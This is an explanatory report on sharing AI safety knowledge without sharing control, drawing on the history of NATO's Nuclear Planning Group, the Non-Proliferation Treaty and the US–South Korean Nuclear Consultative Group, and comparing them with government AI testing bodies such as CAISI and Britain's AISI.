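# Sharing safety knowledge without sharing control: advisory arrangements for AI developers and governments

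## What does it mean to share safety knowledge but not control?

Since 2023, South Korean and American officials have met in the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) to discuss planning for a nuclear crisis on the Korean Peninsula. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and can neither order nor stop an American launch.

The group originated at a summit in April 2023. In the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023), better known as the Washington Declaration, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible nuclear use on the peninsula. This commits the United States only to trying to consult. As Cho and Kim reported in *Washington-Seoul alliance is a 'nuclear alliance,' US official says* (2024), Vipin Narang, the Pentagon official who co-chaired the group, later said that only the US president can authorise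 the use of American nuclear weapons.

When one party has a dangerous technology that would harm others if it went wrong, that party can keep everything to itself, hand the technology over, or share its plans, its view of the risks and its safety methods while keeping the technology and the decisions. Artificial intelligence now raises this choice for companies as well as states, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and nearly everyone else has a stake in what those systems do.

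### Holder, outsider, consultation, veto, control

The holder is the state or firm that has the technology and decides how it is used. An outsider is a state or firm that is affected by the technology but does not control it. Control means having custody of the technology, physically or technically, and the power to decide whether anyone builds, uses, releases or stops it. Consultation is a right to hear about a decision in advance and comment on it, but not to make or block it. A veto is a right to block a decision. Safety knowledge is whatever helps prevent accidents, misuse or unauthorised use, such as incident reports, test methods and operating procedures.

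In practice, it can be hard to tell consultation from a veto. The United States stations roughly 100 nuclear bombs in five European NATO countries, and NATO states that Washington keeps "absolute control and custody" of them. But the allies consult on nuclear matters in a group that includes every ally except France and decides by consensus, according to NATO's official description, *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*. NATO's published position is that a nuclear mission needs this group's approval, so each member would seem to have a veto.

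Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, doubts that this amounts to much, because most allies have few practical means of stopping the United States from using its own weapons with its own aircraft. Countries that host the bombs have somewhat more leverage. In Italy, for example, Italian crews would deliver the bombs from Ghedi and could refuse to fly, although American crews would deliver those from Aviano. Michaels (2022), in *NATO Nuclear Use Decision-Making During the Cold War*, found that the alliance deliberately kept the procedure vague because a clear veto would have weakened the deterrent and settling the matter openly risked splitting the allies. An outsider may therefore have a formal right to block an action without the physical ability to do so, or the ability without the right.

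### The minimum on AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer makes it by running huge amounts of data through a network of simple calculations and adjusting the network's numbers until the results are good. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most customers use the model without receiving its weights, by sending requests to machines that the developer or a cloud company operates.

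A capability test measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. A safeguard is meant to keep such an ability from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they also add filters. In a 2023 account of its AI safety policies, Microsoft described systems that screen both what users type and what the model produces.

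### The steps of access

An outsider can have seven levels of access. At the lowest level, the outsider learns about events after they happen. At successively higher levels, it learns about plans in advance, comments on them, joins exercises, tests the technology directly, and takes custody of it. At the highest level, it shares in the decisions.

The least that the party in control can offer others is to inform them after the event. Canada came close to this position in the 1960s. Its agreement with Washington required both governments to authorise the use of nuclear weapons based in Canada, but, as Majnemer recounts, procedures finalised in 1965 let the commander of North American air defence bypass Ottawa in an emergency such as a Soviet attack. Canada might then have learned of the release only once it was under way. Incident reports are the equivalent for AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues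 (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so outsiders miss whatever never reached the press.

Briefings give a partner information in advance. The NCG lets the two allies exchange information before a crisis on questions such as whether a nuclear strike would be militarily necessary or would contaminate allied territory. Mount (2024), in *Washington and Seoul Are Preparing to Consult in a Nuclear Crisis*, proposes going further by showing the South Korean president the same kinds of nuclear and non-nuclear options that the US president would see. In AI, leading American companies voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, known until recently as CAISI and now as CAISSI (ABC News, *Staff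 at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

An outsider that comments on a plan can also try to change it. Mount considers the secure channel between the two presidents the most important part of the Korean arrangement, because Seoul could use it to tell the White House its preferences while the decision was still open. CAISI does a modest version of this for AI as part of its work. Under voluntary agreements, it assesses frontier models and gives the developers feedback, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

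The allies practise together in exercises. NATO holds Steadfast Noon every year, with nuclear-capable aircraft but no live nuclear weapons, and the Washington Declaration set up a table-top simulation for the United States and South Korea. The AI examples look more like shared laboratory work than rehearsals for an emergency. The American and British AI safety institutes have run a joint testing exercise, and Bucknall and colleagues describe a pilot in which an international network of such institutes used testing software from two of its members.

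Outsiders have done more hands-on testing of AI models than of nuclear weapons. CAISI tests models before their release, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, and its British counterpart, AISI, has found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the safety documents for their own models. Nuclear states do not give allies warheads to test for faults. The closest equivalent is the training described in the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, in which personnel from non-nuclear allies learn to handle American weapons that stay in American custody in peacetime.

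In an advisory arrangement, an outside tester leaves with findings, while the holder keeps the model and decides what to do with it. An outsider has fuller access if they also have custody of the technology, share in decisions about it, or use it for their own purposes. NATO's host countries fall between the two, since their crews train in peacetime to deliver nuclear weapons that they would receive only if the US president released them.

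That wartime release is the nuclear example of custody. An AI example comes from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In August 2025 the laboratory announced that its supercomputer Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI had attached conditions. Its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security work. It also mentions safety consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. Neither announcement mentions the weights, so it is unclear how far the laboratory's possession of the model extends.

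A 1962 agreement with Washington gave Italy a say, at least on paper, in the use of American weapons stockpiled in Italy, by requiring both governments to agree to it. Among AI firms, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, to review models before release, and it reviewed GPT-4 among others. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. If that account is right, Microsoft could skip the board's approval because it was able to run the model itself. The American bombs in Europe carry permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code, so their custodians could not skip Washington's approval so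 easily.

### Why a holder shares, and why an outsider settles for less

The holder of safety knowledge shares it partly to protect itself, because an accident with someone else's weapon can start a war that the holder has to fight. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. They see a parallel in AI, where a state that found a reliable way to keep a system from copying and improving itself without human approval might gain by giving the method to a rival, provided that it revealed nothing sensitive.

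With allies, the holder's motive is mostly to reassure them. A government that trusts the holder's protection has less reason to build a bomb of its own. In the same paragraph of the Washington Declaration, the United States promises to consult South Korea, and South Korea's president reaffirms his country's commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it renounces nuclear weapons. The holder also gets help and information in return. Narang said that the United States needed conventional military support from its allies, and Mount observes that a US president cannot make an informed decision about the Korean peninsula without knowing what Seoul wants.

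For the outsider, the alternatives to consultation have serious drawbacks. When more South Koreans began calling for their own bomb in 2024, Narang told Cho and Kim that building one would breach the treaty, probably bring sanctions and make the country "an international pariah". He added that South Korea would be vulnerable to a North Korean nuclear attack while it was still building. He had every reason to make the consequences sound severe, though the delay at least is hard to dispute. Consultation is available sooner and gives the outsider some influence. Mount thinks a South Korean leader on the phone might persuade the president, or the officials who have to judge whether a strike would be legal.

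The cost argument also applies to AI. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News. That pays for some testing of frontier models but is far too little to develop one.

### Is the advice empty, and does the knowledge leak?

Critics of such bodies say advice without power is empty. Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, told Cho and Kim that he could not tell whether South Korea really had a part in planning the use of nuclear weapons, which its president had asked for. CAISI has drawn the same complaint. In mid-2026 the US administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence compared with a struggle among the president's advisers. Neither the developers nor anyone else in the federal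 government was "legally obliged to listen". The White House had already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House.

Britain's AISI is a partial counterexample to this complaint. It has no direct regulatory powers either, but developers publish its findings and other parts of the British government appear to use them. According to Transformer's comparison, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, as well as close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services. Advice can evidently have influence without legal force, but that influence then depends on money and goodwill, which a government can withdraw.

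The other standing objection is that sharing safety knowledge can help a rival make its models more capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models less harmful, but it also makes them more useful. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Test methods can also reveal how to make a model perform better, because testers have to get it to perform at its best to find out the worst it could do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and was included in the standing instructions of some later models. The risk depends heavily on the subject, and the same researchers consider shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems safer areas for cooperation than joint testing.

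Answering one objection strengthens the other, because an adviser needs to see more to have any influence, and each further disclosure gives the holder of the information more to lose.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

A frontier model usually belongs to a firm, which some government can pass laws for, whereas a nuclear weapon belongs to a state, which no outsider can pass laws for. The US government used this power over Anthropic when it restricted Mythos and Fable, and South Korea has never had such power over the United States. A developer's home government may therefore join an advisory body as an outsider and still keep something like a veto in reserve. Foreign governments are in a position much closer to South Korea's.

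AI developers also sell access to their models, whereas nobody sells warheads commercially. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Outsiders therefore need no special privilege to use a released model, but they lack the weights and knowledge of models before release. Selling models also gives developers a reason for secrecy unrelated to safety, because the developers they would share knowledge with may compete for the same customers.

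Model weights also differ from bombs because they can be copied. The United States can count its bombs in Europe and, if necessary, try to fly them home. When Los Alamos began to run o3, OpenAI still had the model, and if a set of weights escapes, recovering one copy does nothing about the others. So an owner can't lend weights the way it can lend a bomb, unless it trusts the borrower or controls the machine they run on.

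Nuclear arrangements also have more time to develop, because the weapons change more slowly than AI models. NATO's planning group has met since 1967, and the weapons it discusses stay in service for decades. OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories, announced in January 2025, provided for "o1 or another o-series model". By August the laboratory was running o3, and by the summer of 2026 the US government was deciding whether to let OpenAI release GPT-5.6.

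## How did NATO come to share nuclear planning instead of nuclear weapons?

NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) in December 1966, twelve years after the first American atomic weapons reached Europe. For about six of those years, the allies had argued over whether to own a nuclear force together. They ended up with regular meetings in which the United States explained its weapons and the others commented on the plans.

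### Secrecy in the 1950s

In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely on its capacity to retaliate "instantly by means and at places of our own choosing". Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, wondered whether "our" included the allies. He proposed the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". Michaels titled his history of the subject after a later variant, *No Annihilation Without Representation*.

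NATO's plans soon depended on nuclear weapons. In November 1954 the alliance adopted a strategy paper that called it "militarily essential" for its forces to be able to use them from the outset of a war. Michaels found that senior officers had wanted the paper to include the authority to use the weapons, but that the final text left out every reference to that authority.

The allies knew little about the nuclear weapons their defence relied on. *A Nuclear Education* (Sayle, 2020) describes how American officials released only limited information, even about weapons in NATO's own war plans. Field Marshal Montgomery, the British deputy to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought there was too much "United States Eyes Only" at headquarters. In 1952 Britain wanted to keep atomic questions out of the North Atlantic Council, where all the allies meet, because it feared a public split. A year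 later the Americans pressed NATO's secretary general not to raise some of these questions there.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, European governments began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. That December, NATO agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe. The United States would hold the warheads until the president released them to allied forces in a war. This became the basis of nuclear sharing. By 1960 the stockpile held thousands of warheads, according to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017).

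Even senior people disagreed about who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 West Germany's top general, Adolf Heusinger, said NATO's supreme commander needed the Council's unanimous approval. His defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, said the American president's authority was also sufficient, and admitted that somebody had deliberately left the question vague. In 1959 State Department officials had been surprised to find Pentagon planners assuming an arrangement that NATO did not have.

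### Athens and the Multilateral Force

In May 1961 the United States asked its allies how NATO might control some or all of its nuclear weapons. Dirk Stikker, the secretary general, suggested either weighted voting or leaving the decision to a small group of states. The United States accepted neither. In 1963 Klaus Knorr, an American strategist, proposed that five allies should decide by majority in wartime, so three countries without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain. Michaels calls this scarcely credible. Voting could have given the allies much more say than they already had only if the United States could be outvoted, and so lose control of its weapons.

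In Athens in May 1962, the allies' foreign and defence ministers settled for sharing information about the role of nuclear weapons in the alliance's defence. Their communiqué, which appears in *Nuclear Planning Group*, a 2017 booklet from NATO's archives, announced special procedures for doing so. The ministers also approved the Athens Guidelines, which set out when they would consult about using nuclear weapons. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued publicly for keeping planning and executive authority in one place. In his "No Cities" speech that year, he called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent".

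The United States was promoting a shared nuclear force called the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. Its December 1960 proposal would have assigned five submarines with Polaris missiles to the alliance. According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, the US president would have kept sole control of the missiles through permissive action links. In February 1963, President Kennedy switched the plan to surface ships.

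The fleet was meant to give West Germany more say in nuclear matters without giving it a bomb of its own. That month, McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. West Germany was the one that most worried both Washington and Moscow.

Almost nobody else liked the fleet. Britain preferred submarines and bombers and was suspicious of German involvement. France objected to the stronger American leadership it implied. The Pentagon considered the extra missiles redundant. Selezneva describes West Germany as the only strong supporter, and that support alarmed the Soviet Union. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned in December 1964 that Moscow would regard the force as a "hostile act". Nobody worked out how the fleet could get round an American veto either, and as long as the veto stood, the allies would have helped to crew ships whose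 missiles they could not fire without Washington's consent.

That month President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree. Alberque recounts that Johnson leaked his own instructions to a newspaper to let Moscow and the fleet's supporters in the State Department know. Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, combining British bombers and submarines, American submarines and some ships with mixed crews. Johnson realised that no terms would satisfy both Britain and West Germany. Strauss later joked that the British proposal had sunk the original fleet before either was built. In September 1966 the German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected "a hardware solution" any longer. "Hardware" meant shared weapons, and American officials called the planning and consultation that replaced them "software".

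### The Special Committee

At a meeting of defence ministers in Paris that began on 31 May 1965, McNamara proposed a select committee to work out how allies could take part in nuclear planning. Ten countries joined, but France did not. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* describes the committee's first meeting, on 27 November, from the viewpoint of officials who badly wanted it to succeed.

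Almost everything had been arranged in advance, including three working groups, on data and intelligence, communications, and nuclear planning. Each group was to have four members until the Netherlands insisted on five, expecting to take the fifth seat in the planning group as the representative of the smaller countries. Canada, Turkey and Belgium objected, which left four governments competing for a seat that carried no power over any warhead. The ministers finally withdrew to a private room and drew lots, and Turkey joined the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy in the planning group.

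Denis Healey, the British defence minister, told the meeting that NATO had "all the hardware we need for any conceivable purpose". He thought it lacked the political machinery for deciding whether to use that hardware. His West German counterpart, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, made clear that his government did not regard the committee as a substitute for a collective force. The Americans, who held the weapons, would also set much of the agenda, because they intended to chair the planning group, draft its papers, and consult Britain and West Germany before the other members.

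The planning group met in Washington in February 1966 and reviewed the Soviet threat, the forces available, the plans and the likely outcomes of a nuclear war. In April it added targeting to its work programme. In September, Hughes (1966) asked in a State Department study, *The Special Committee*, whether such a body could satisfy European nuclear aspirations. By December the allies had made the arrangement permanent. They created a Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee for every ally that wanted to join and a smaller Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) for the detailed work. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats in the NPG, and other countries took one-year turns in the remaining three.

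Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey held those three seats when the NPG first met, in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. NATO's *First meeting of the NPG* records that McNamara led the discussion of long-range nuclear forces and missile defence, and Healey that of tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The Turkish minister led the discussion of atomic demolition munitions, nuclear explosives that troops would put in place by hand, and the German minister led that of the role of host countries. The seven concluded that NATO had enough long-range and tactical nuclear weapons, and ordered several studies of how it might use the tactical ones.

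### What the ministers learned

At the committee's first meeting, McNamara had told the ministers how many American warheads were in Europe, of what types, in which countries, and which countries' forces would deliver them. He withheld the explosive power of those warheads, but disclosed both the total numbers and the yields for America's strategic forces. The ministers could share the figures with colleagues in their own governments who needed to know. This was a large change for allies who had spent the 1950s planning a nuclear war on partial information.

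Sayle calls it "a nuclear education" and attributes it to American self-interest. Officials in Washington had gradually concluded that some of the alliance's worst tensions arose because the allies didn't know how large the American arsenal was or what it was for. McNamara decided that the United States would be better off telling them.

Ministers who knew the numbers had less reason to ask for more weapons. Healey drew that conclusion as soon as he saw McNamara's figures, and the seven ministers of 1967 agreed that the existing forces were adequate. This suggests that educating ministers worked as McNamara hoped. The evidence is not very strong, because Britain had its own nuclear weapons and had never liked the mixed-crew fleet, so Healey needed little persuading.

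### How the NPG works today

The rotation of seats ended in 1979, and all the allies but France now sit in the NPG. Its meetings are usually between defence ministers, and NATO's secretary general chairs them. The allies' ambassadors to NATO also meet as the NPG, as they did in 1968 and 1974 to discuss consultation in wartime. A Staff Group of officials from the national delegations prepares the meetings and carries out the detailed work. A senior member of NATO's staff chairs this group.

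The United States chairs the High Level Group, the senior advisory body to the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), in which policy directors from the national capitals discuss plans, forces and exercises. In 1998 and 1999 the High Level Group took over the work of a separate committee on weapons safety. The NPG's remit now also covers the safety and security of the weapons and the systems for communicating about them and controlling them.

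NATO says only that France has chosen not to take part, but the history suggests why. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct NATO's nuclear strategy together, and Washington refused. In 1966 he took France out of the integrated military command, and the NPG was open only to countries inside it. France returned to the command in 2009 but did not join the NPG. French governments have long resisted any limit on their control over their own weapons. President Mitterrand promised in 1986 to consult West Germany before using short-range nuclear weapons on German soil, but when the Cold War ended the two governments had still not settled how this would work.

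NATO describes the NPG as a forum for both consultation and decision-making. Its members decide together on nuclear policy and doctrine, exercises, and posture (the kinds of forces NATO keeps and how it deploys them). But the decision to release the weapons rests with the American president for American weapons and the British prime minister for British ones.

The NPG's role in a war remains unclear. NATO states that through the NPG the allies keep political control of its nuclear deterrent "at all times and under all circumstances". But Michaels found that during the Cold War the NPG handled only peacetime planning. Consultation on using nuclear weapons would have taken place in the Council or in the Defence Planning Committee, which met without France. The Council now leaves nuclear decisions to the NPG, so the NPG's role may have grown.

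### Consultation in a war

At the Special Committee's first meeting, Canada's defence minister, Paul Hellyer, asked what would happen if NATO's supreme commander wanted to use nuclear weapons. He asked whether the Council would have to agree unanimously, and whether one country could stop the commander, or delay him by failing to decide. According to the U.S. State Department telegram, nobody answered directly.

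The Athens Guidelines had dealt with part of this by distinguishing three kinds of attack. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation. A decision to use nuclear weapons was "subject to prior consultation" in the Council only in a more ambiguous case, where conventional forces could not hold back a lesser attack. The commitment to consult was firmest where the allies would probably have the most time, and it applied only if time and circumstances permitted. A 1985 US Senate report inferred from this that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command could release the weapons without it.

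The question became more pressing in 1967, when NATO adopted a strategy known as flexible response. If conventional defence failed, NATO would start with a few selected nuclear strikes rather than a massive one. The first strikes would land outside Soviet territory, elsewhere in Europe or at sea, so the countries in between wanted a say. In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries where the weapons would be launched or would land, those that supplied or manned the delivery systems, and those that supplied the warheads, which included the United States.

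That summer the secretary general, Manlio Brosio, had his staff send every government a questionnaire. It asked who could start a consultation, who would make the final decision, and whether the allies should try to reach a common view. The United States chose not to answer. By December the others largely agreed that governments needed a way to express their views and that the nuclear power would still decide. Canadian and British representatives suggested that the Council might even block the use of weapons that the president had already released.

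American officials objected that an enemy might then hope to paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of communication. In February 1969 Brosio told the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that even the smallest countries needed a plausible way, fixed in advance, to have their say in a crisis. Laird replied that detailed procedures could constrain the decision-maker and tempt the Soviet Union to test the alliance. Among themselves, American officials noted that the United States need not consult NATO about a formal request from the supreme commander until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it.

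Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, told a meeting in 1974 that consultation did not aim at "the development of a collective view". In 1973, the United States had promised the Soviet Union "urgent consultations" if nuclear war threatened. It had not consulted all its allies about that promise, and some of them complained that it now seemed to put Moscow ahead of them.

But the vagueness also suited some allies. A slow decision could have meant more destruction inside West Germany, and German officials accepted that giving several governments a veto would weaken deterrence. In the 1950s, members of the Danish government had worried that the public would press them to oppose using nuclear weapons if it knew Denmark could influence the decision. An unwritten procedure helped governments avoid that pressure.

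Allies with bargaining power obtained separate promises. Britain had an understanding that the president and the prime minister would reach a joint decision before American nuclear forces went into action from British bases. From 1971 the British prime minister had to consult the German chancellor about British weapons stored in Germany, but did not need his agreement. In 1983 British ministers considered asking for a dual key on American cruise missiles, so that neither country could fire them alone. They decided against it because it would have implied that they had lost confidence in Washington. They still had some leverage, because the crews planned to fire the missiles from sites outside the bases and would have needed the British authorities' cooperation to get there.

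The vagueness caused problems in exercises. In 1966 somebody asked the supreme commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, and he said he put them on the secretary general's desk. Two years later, staff officers practised wording such requests so that the situation sounded desperate enough for approval. Messages took so long to reach the capitals that commanders had to send a warning before the request itself. An American review of a 1977 exercise criticised players for tending to skip the hard decisions about getting 15 nations to go to war at once. Many of those players were standing in for the politicians who would have made the real decisions, so the exercises tested the message system much better than the consultation.

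The vagueness also hid little from Moscow. In 1983 the KGB sent some of its stations instructions that described NATO's consultations fairly accurately, including that the nuclear powers would hear the others' views and then decide for themselves. The KGB wanted its officers to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack and expected consultations to be one of the signs, so asking the allies for their views could have alerted Moscow.

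Michaels concludes that NATO put its unity in peacetime first and accepted the risk of chaos in wartime. No war has tested his conclusion, but the exercises support it.

### Where the Non-Proliferation Treaty draws the line

The NPG and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape in the same months of 1966, and settling each made the other easier to settle. Article I of the treaty bars nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and Article II bars other states from receiving them. As the result of a bargain, neither article covers planning or consultation.

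The American draft of August 1965 prohibited transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state that had none, which would still have allowed a multinational fleet. The Soviet draft of September would have denied such states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the US National Security Council, feared that the word "participate" would outlaw the arrangements NATO already had. He also guessed that Moscow might drop this language if Washington dropped the Multilateral Force.

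In New York in September 1966, American and Soviet negotiators went through the treaty text word by word. The Soviet side dropped its proposed bans on "participation in" nuclear arrangements, on "access" to the weapons, on training information and on stationing weapons in allied countries. The American side accepted a ban on transfers through groups of states, which ruled out a fleet whose member states jointly owned its warheads. Gromyko said that the Soviet Union was not asking for a ban on consultation. According to Alberque, the two sides also agreed that the treaty would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them.

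The treaty allows allies to discuss targets because consultation doesn't transfer control of the weapons. Allies can also host American bombs, buy aircraft to carry them and train the crews, as long as the United States keeps custody of the warheads and the power to release them.

War was the awkward case, because custody of a bomb would change hands if the president released it to an Italian crew. The United States addressed this in written answers for its allies, which it also gave to the Soviet delegation in April 1967. It argued that stationing weapons in Europe involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and that the treaty would no longer be controlling at that point. The Soviet delegation took the paper without comment, as American officials had hoped. They needed Moscow not to contradict them in public while the Senate considered the treaty.

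According to Selezneva, the Soviet Union always thought that nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but it restrained its criticism while it kept its own nuclear weapons in allied countries. Moscow withdrew those weapons after the Cold War, and since 2014 Russia has claimed that NATO's arrangements breach both articles. In 2015 a Russian official objected to the training of allied crews and to their countries' part in nuclear planning.

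The record weighs against Russia's position on planning. According to American notes, Gromyko twice told the Americans in the autumn of 1966 that the treaty should not ban consultation, although he reserved the right to raise the subject again. Whether the treaty allows weapons to be handed to allies in wartime is more open to dispute. Alberque, who was a NATO official when he wrote, reports that both sides agreed the treaty would not cover general war. But that understanding rests on records of conversations and on an American paper that Moscow never endorsed, and it is not in the two articles. The NPG could continue without that understanding because the group only consults and never has to take custody of a weapon.

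## Did allies without nuclear weapons settle for consultation?

Neither West Germany nor South Korea has built nuclear weapons, but the demand for more than consultation died down only in West Germany. West Germany stopped pressing for a share in a nuclear force in the mid-1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. South Korea has consulted the United States on nuclear planning since 2023, and a clear majority of South Koreans still tell pollsters that their country should have its own bomb.

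### The 1966 forecast for West Germany

In September 1966 the five defence ministers in the Special Committee's planning group were about to meet in Rome to discuss making the group permanent. Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, sent the acting secretary of state a study of whether that would be enough for the Europeans. He began by identifying two motives for wanting a nuclear role, security and prestige. He found it hard to tell how much each counted because governments preferred to talk about security.

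The problem concerned one country, West Germany. Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons. Hughes thought Italy mainly wanted a place in any important NATO body. Some of the smaller allies doubted that Washington would use its weapons to defend them, but they thought a Soviet attack too unlikely to press the point. West Germany lay in the path of any such attack. It already had some say over the short-range nuclear weapons on its territory, because neither it nor the United States could fire them alone, but it had very little say over American strategic forces.

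The West German government wanted to own part of the strategic force jointly with its allies, even if the Americans kept a veto. Joint ownership would have given it an active part in decisions and tied the United States more closely to its defence. It did not want a bomb of its own. It had formally promised not to make one, and Hughes expected that breaking the promise would turn its European allies, the United States and the Soviet Union against it and leave it less safe.

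Hughes could see the demand fading in what von Hassel, the West German defence minister, said at the meetings after his November 1965 objection. In February 1966 he still said that the committee would not satisfy Germany by itself, but he did not dwell on a collective force. In April he left out his usual statement. When the British proposed in July that the permanent group's mandate not mention shared weapons, he agreed, provided the record showed that ministers could still raise the subject.

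The committee's February meeting opened with questions from ministers of the allies without nuclear weapons. They wanted assurances that an attack on them would bring a timely nuclear response, that nobody would launch nuclear strikes too early, especially from their own territory, and that all the allies would share the risk of devastation as equally as possible. McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years.

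But Hughes gave the committee only part of the credit. Europeans were less afraid of war than they had been in the early 1960s. Many Germans wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, which a shared nuclear force would have hindered. Most allies were still unenthusiastic about such a force. Britain and others wanted a non-proliferation treaty and feared that giving Germany any control over nuclear weapons would end the chance of agreeing on one with Moscow.

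Hughes therefore made the fairly modest forecast that a permanent committee "may well suffice" for Germany's remaining concerns about security and status, if it kept up its momentum. The committee would also put West Germany in NATO's only inner circle, because the alliance had just abolished the Standing Group, a small military body to which West Germany had never belonged. Hughes saw no reason for the demand to revive unless East-West tension rose sharply.

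West Germany got its permanent seat that December. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. West Germany signed it in November 1969, about five weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified it in 1975.

Hughes was right about the outcome, but this is weaker evidence that consultation worked than it looks. He had listed several reasons for Germany to stop asking, and most of them still applied in 1969. Brandt also came to office wanting to improve relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which gave him a reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty regardless of what happened in the NPG. Germany signed even though the allies never agreed on a firm procedure for timely consultation in an emergency, as Hughes had hoped they would.

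The Germans, too, kept a practical role in nuclear sharing as well as being consulted. Their forces continued training to deliver American nuclear weapons in a war.

### What South Korea gained

South Korea started with less, because the United States withdrew its last nuclear weapons from the country in 1991 and South Korean crews have no American bombs to train with. The Korea Economic Institute of America, a Washington research institute, noted that President Yoon Suk Yeol and other officials had floated the idea of a South Korean bomb before the summit of April 2023. Analysts interviewed by Park, of the *South China Morning Post*, saw the summit's outcome as a trade in which Seoul set aside that idea in return for stronger American protection.

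The White House's *Washington Declaration* (2023) supports that reading because it places South Korea's treaty pledge beside the American promise on consultation. South Korea also expressed "full confidence" in American protection, and both governments committed to "deeper, cooperative decision-making" on deterrence. That phrase could suggest a shared decision, but a senior American official ruled out even nuclear sharing the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023).

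The NCG first met in Seoul on 18 July 2023. The White House (2023) said the two sides would work on rules for protecting and sharing information, procedures for consulting in a crisis, and joint plans, exercises and training. They also discussed how South Korea's conventional forces could support an American nuclear operation. The group was to meet every quarter "at appropriate levels".

In July 2024 the two defence ministries signed guidelines for nuclear deterrence and operations on the peninsula, and the two presidents endorsed them. The first simulation followed in Washington on 5 and 6 September. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Simulation* (2024) describes it as a table-top exercise with security, military, diplomatic and intelligence officials from both countries. The statement doesn't describe the scenario or what either side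 learned, so an outsider can't tell whether the players rehearsed a disagreement between the two presidents, which would be the hardest case for the arrangement.

Both countries had changed presidents by the time of the fifth meeting, in December 2025. At the sixth, in Seoul on 11 June 2026, the co-chairs signed security guidelines to protect the information the group needs, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026). The two sides had put such rules on their list almost three years earlier. Partners usually need them before they exchange their most sensitive material, so some of it may have been slow to reach South Korea. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports that the two governments then scheduled a seventh meeting for early December 2026 in Washington.

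Seoul's most practical gain is probably what the two governments call conventional-nuclear integration. Planners work out in advance how South Korean aircraft, missiles and troops would support an American nuclear operation. This planning requires the Americans to disclose at least something about how such an operation would run, and they come to depend on South Korean help. This gives Seoul a little leverage that it would not get from briefings alone.

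The American president still decides whether to use a nuclear weapon, and Washington judges whether consultation is possible at the time. South Korea has no American nuclear weapons on its soil, so it does not even have Italy's option of refusing to fly them.

### How secure the consultation is

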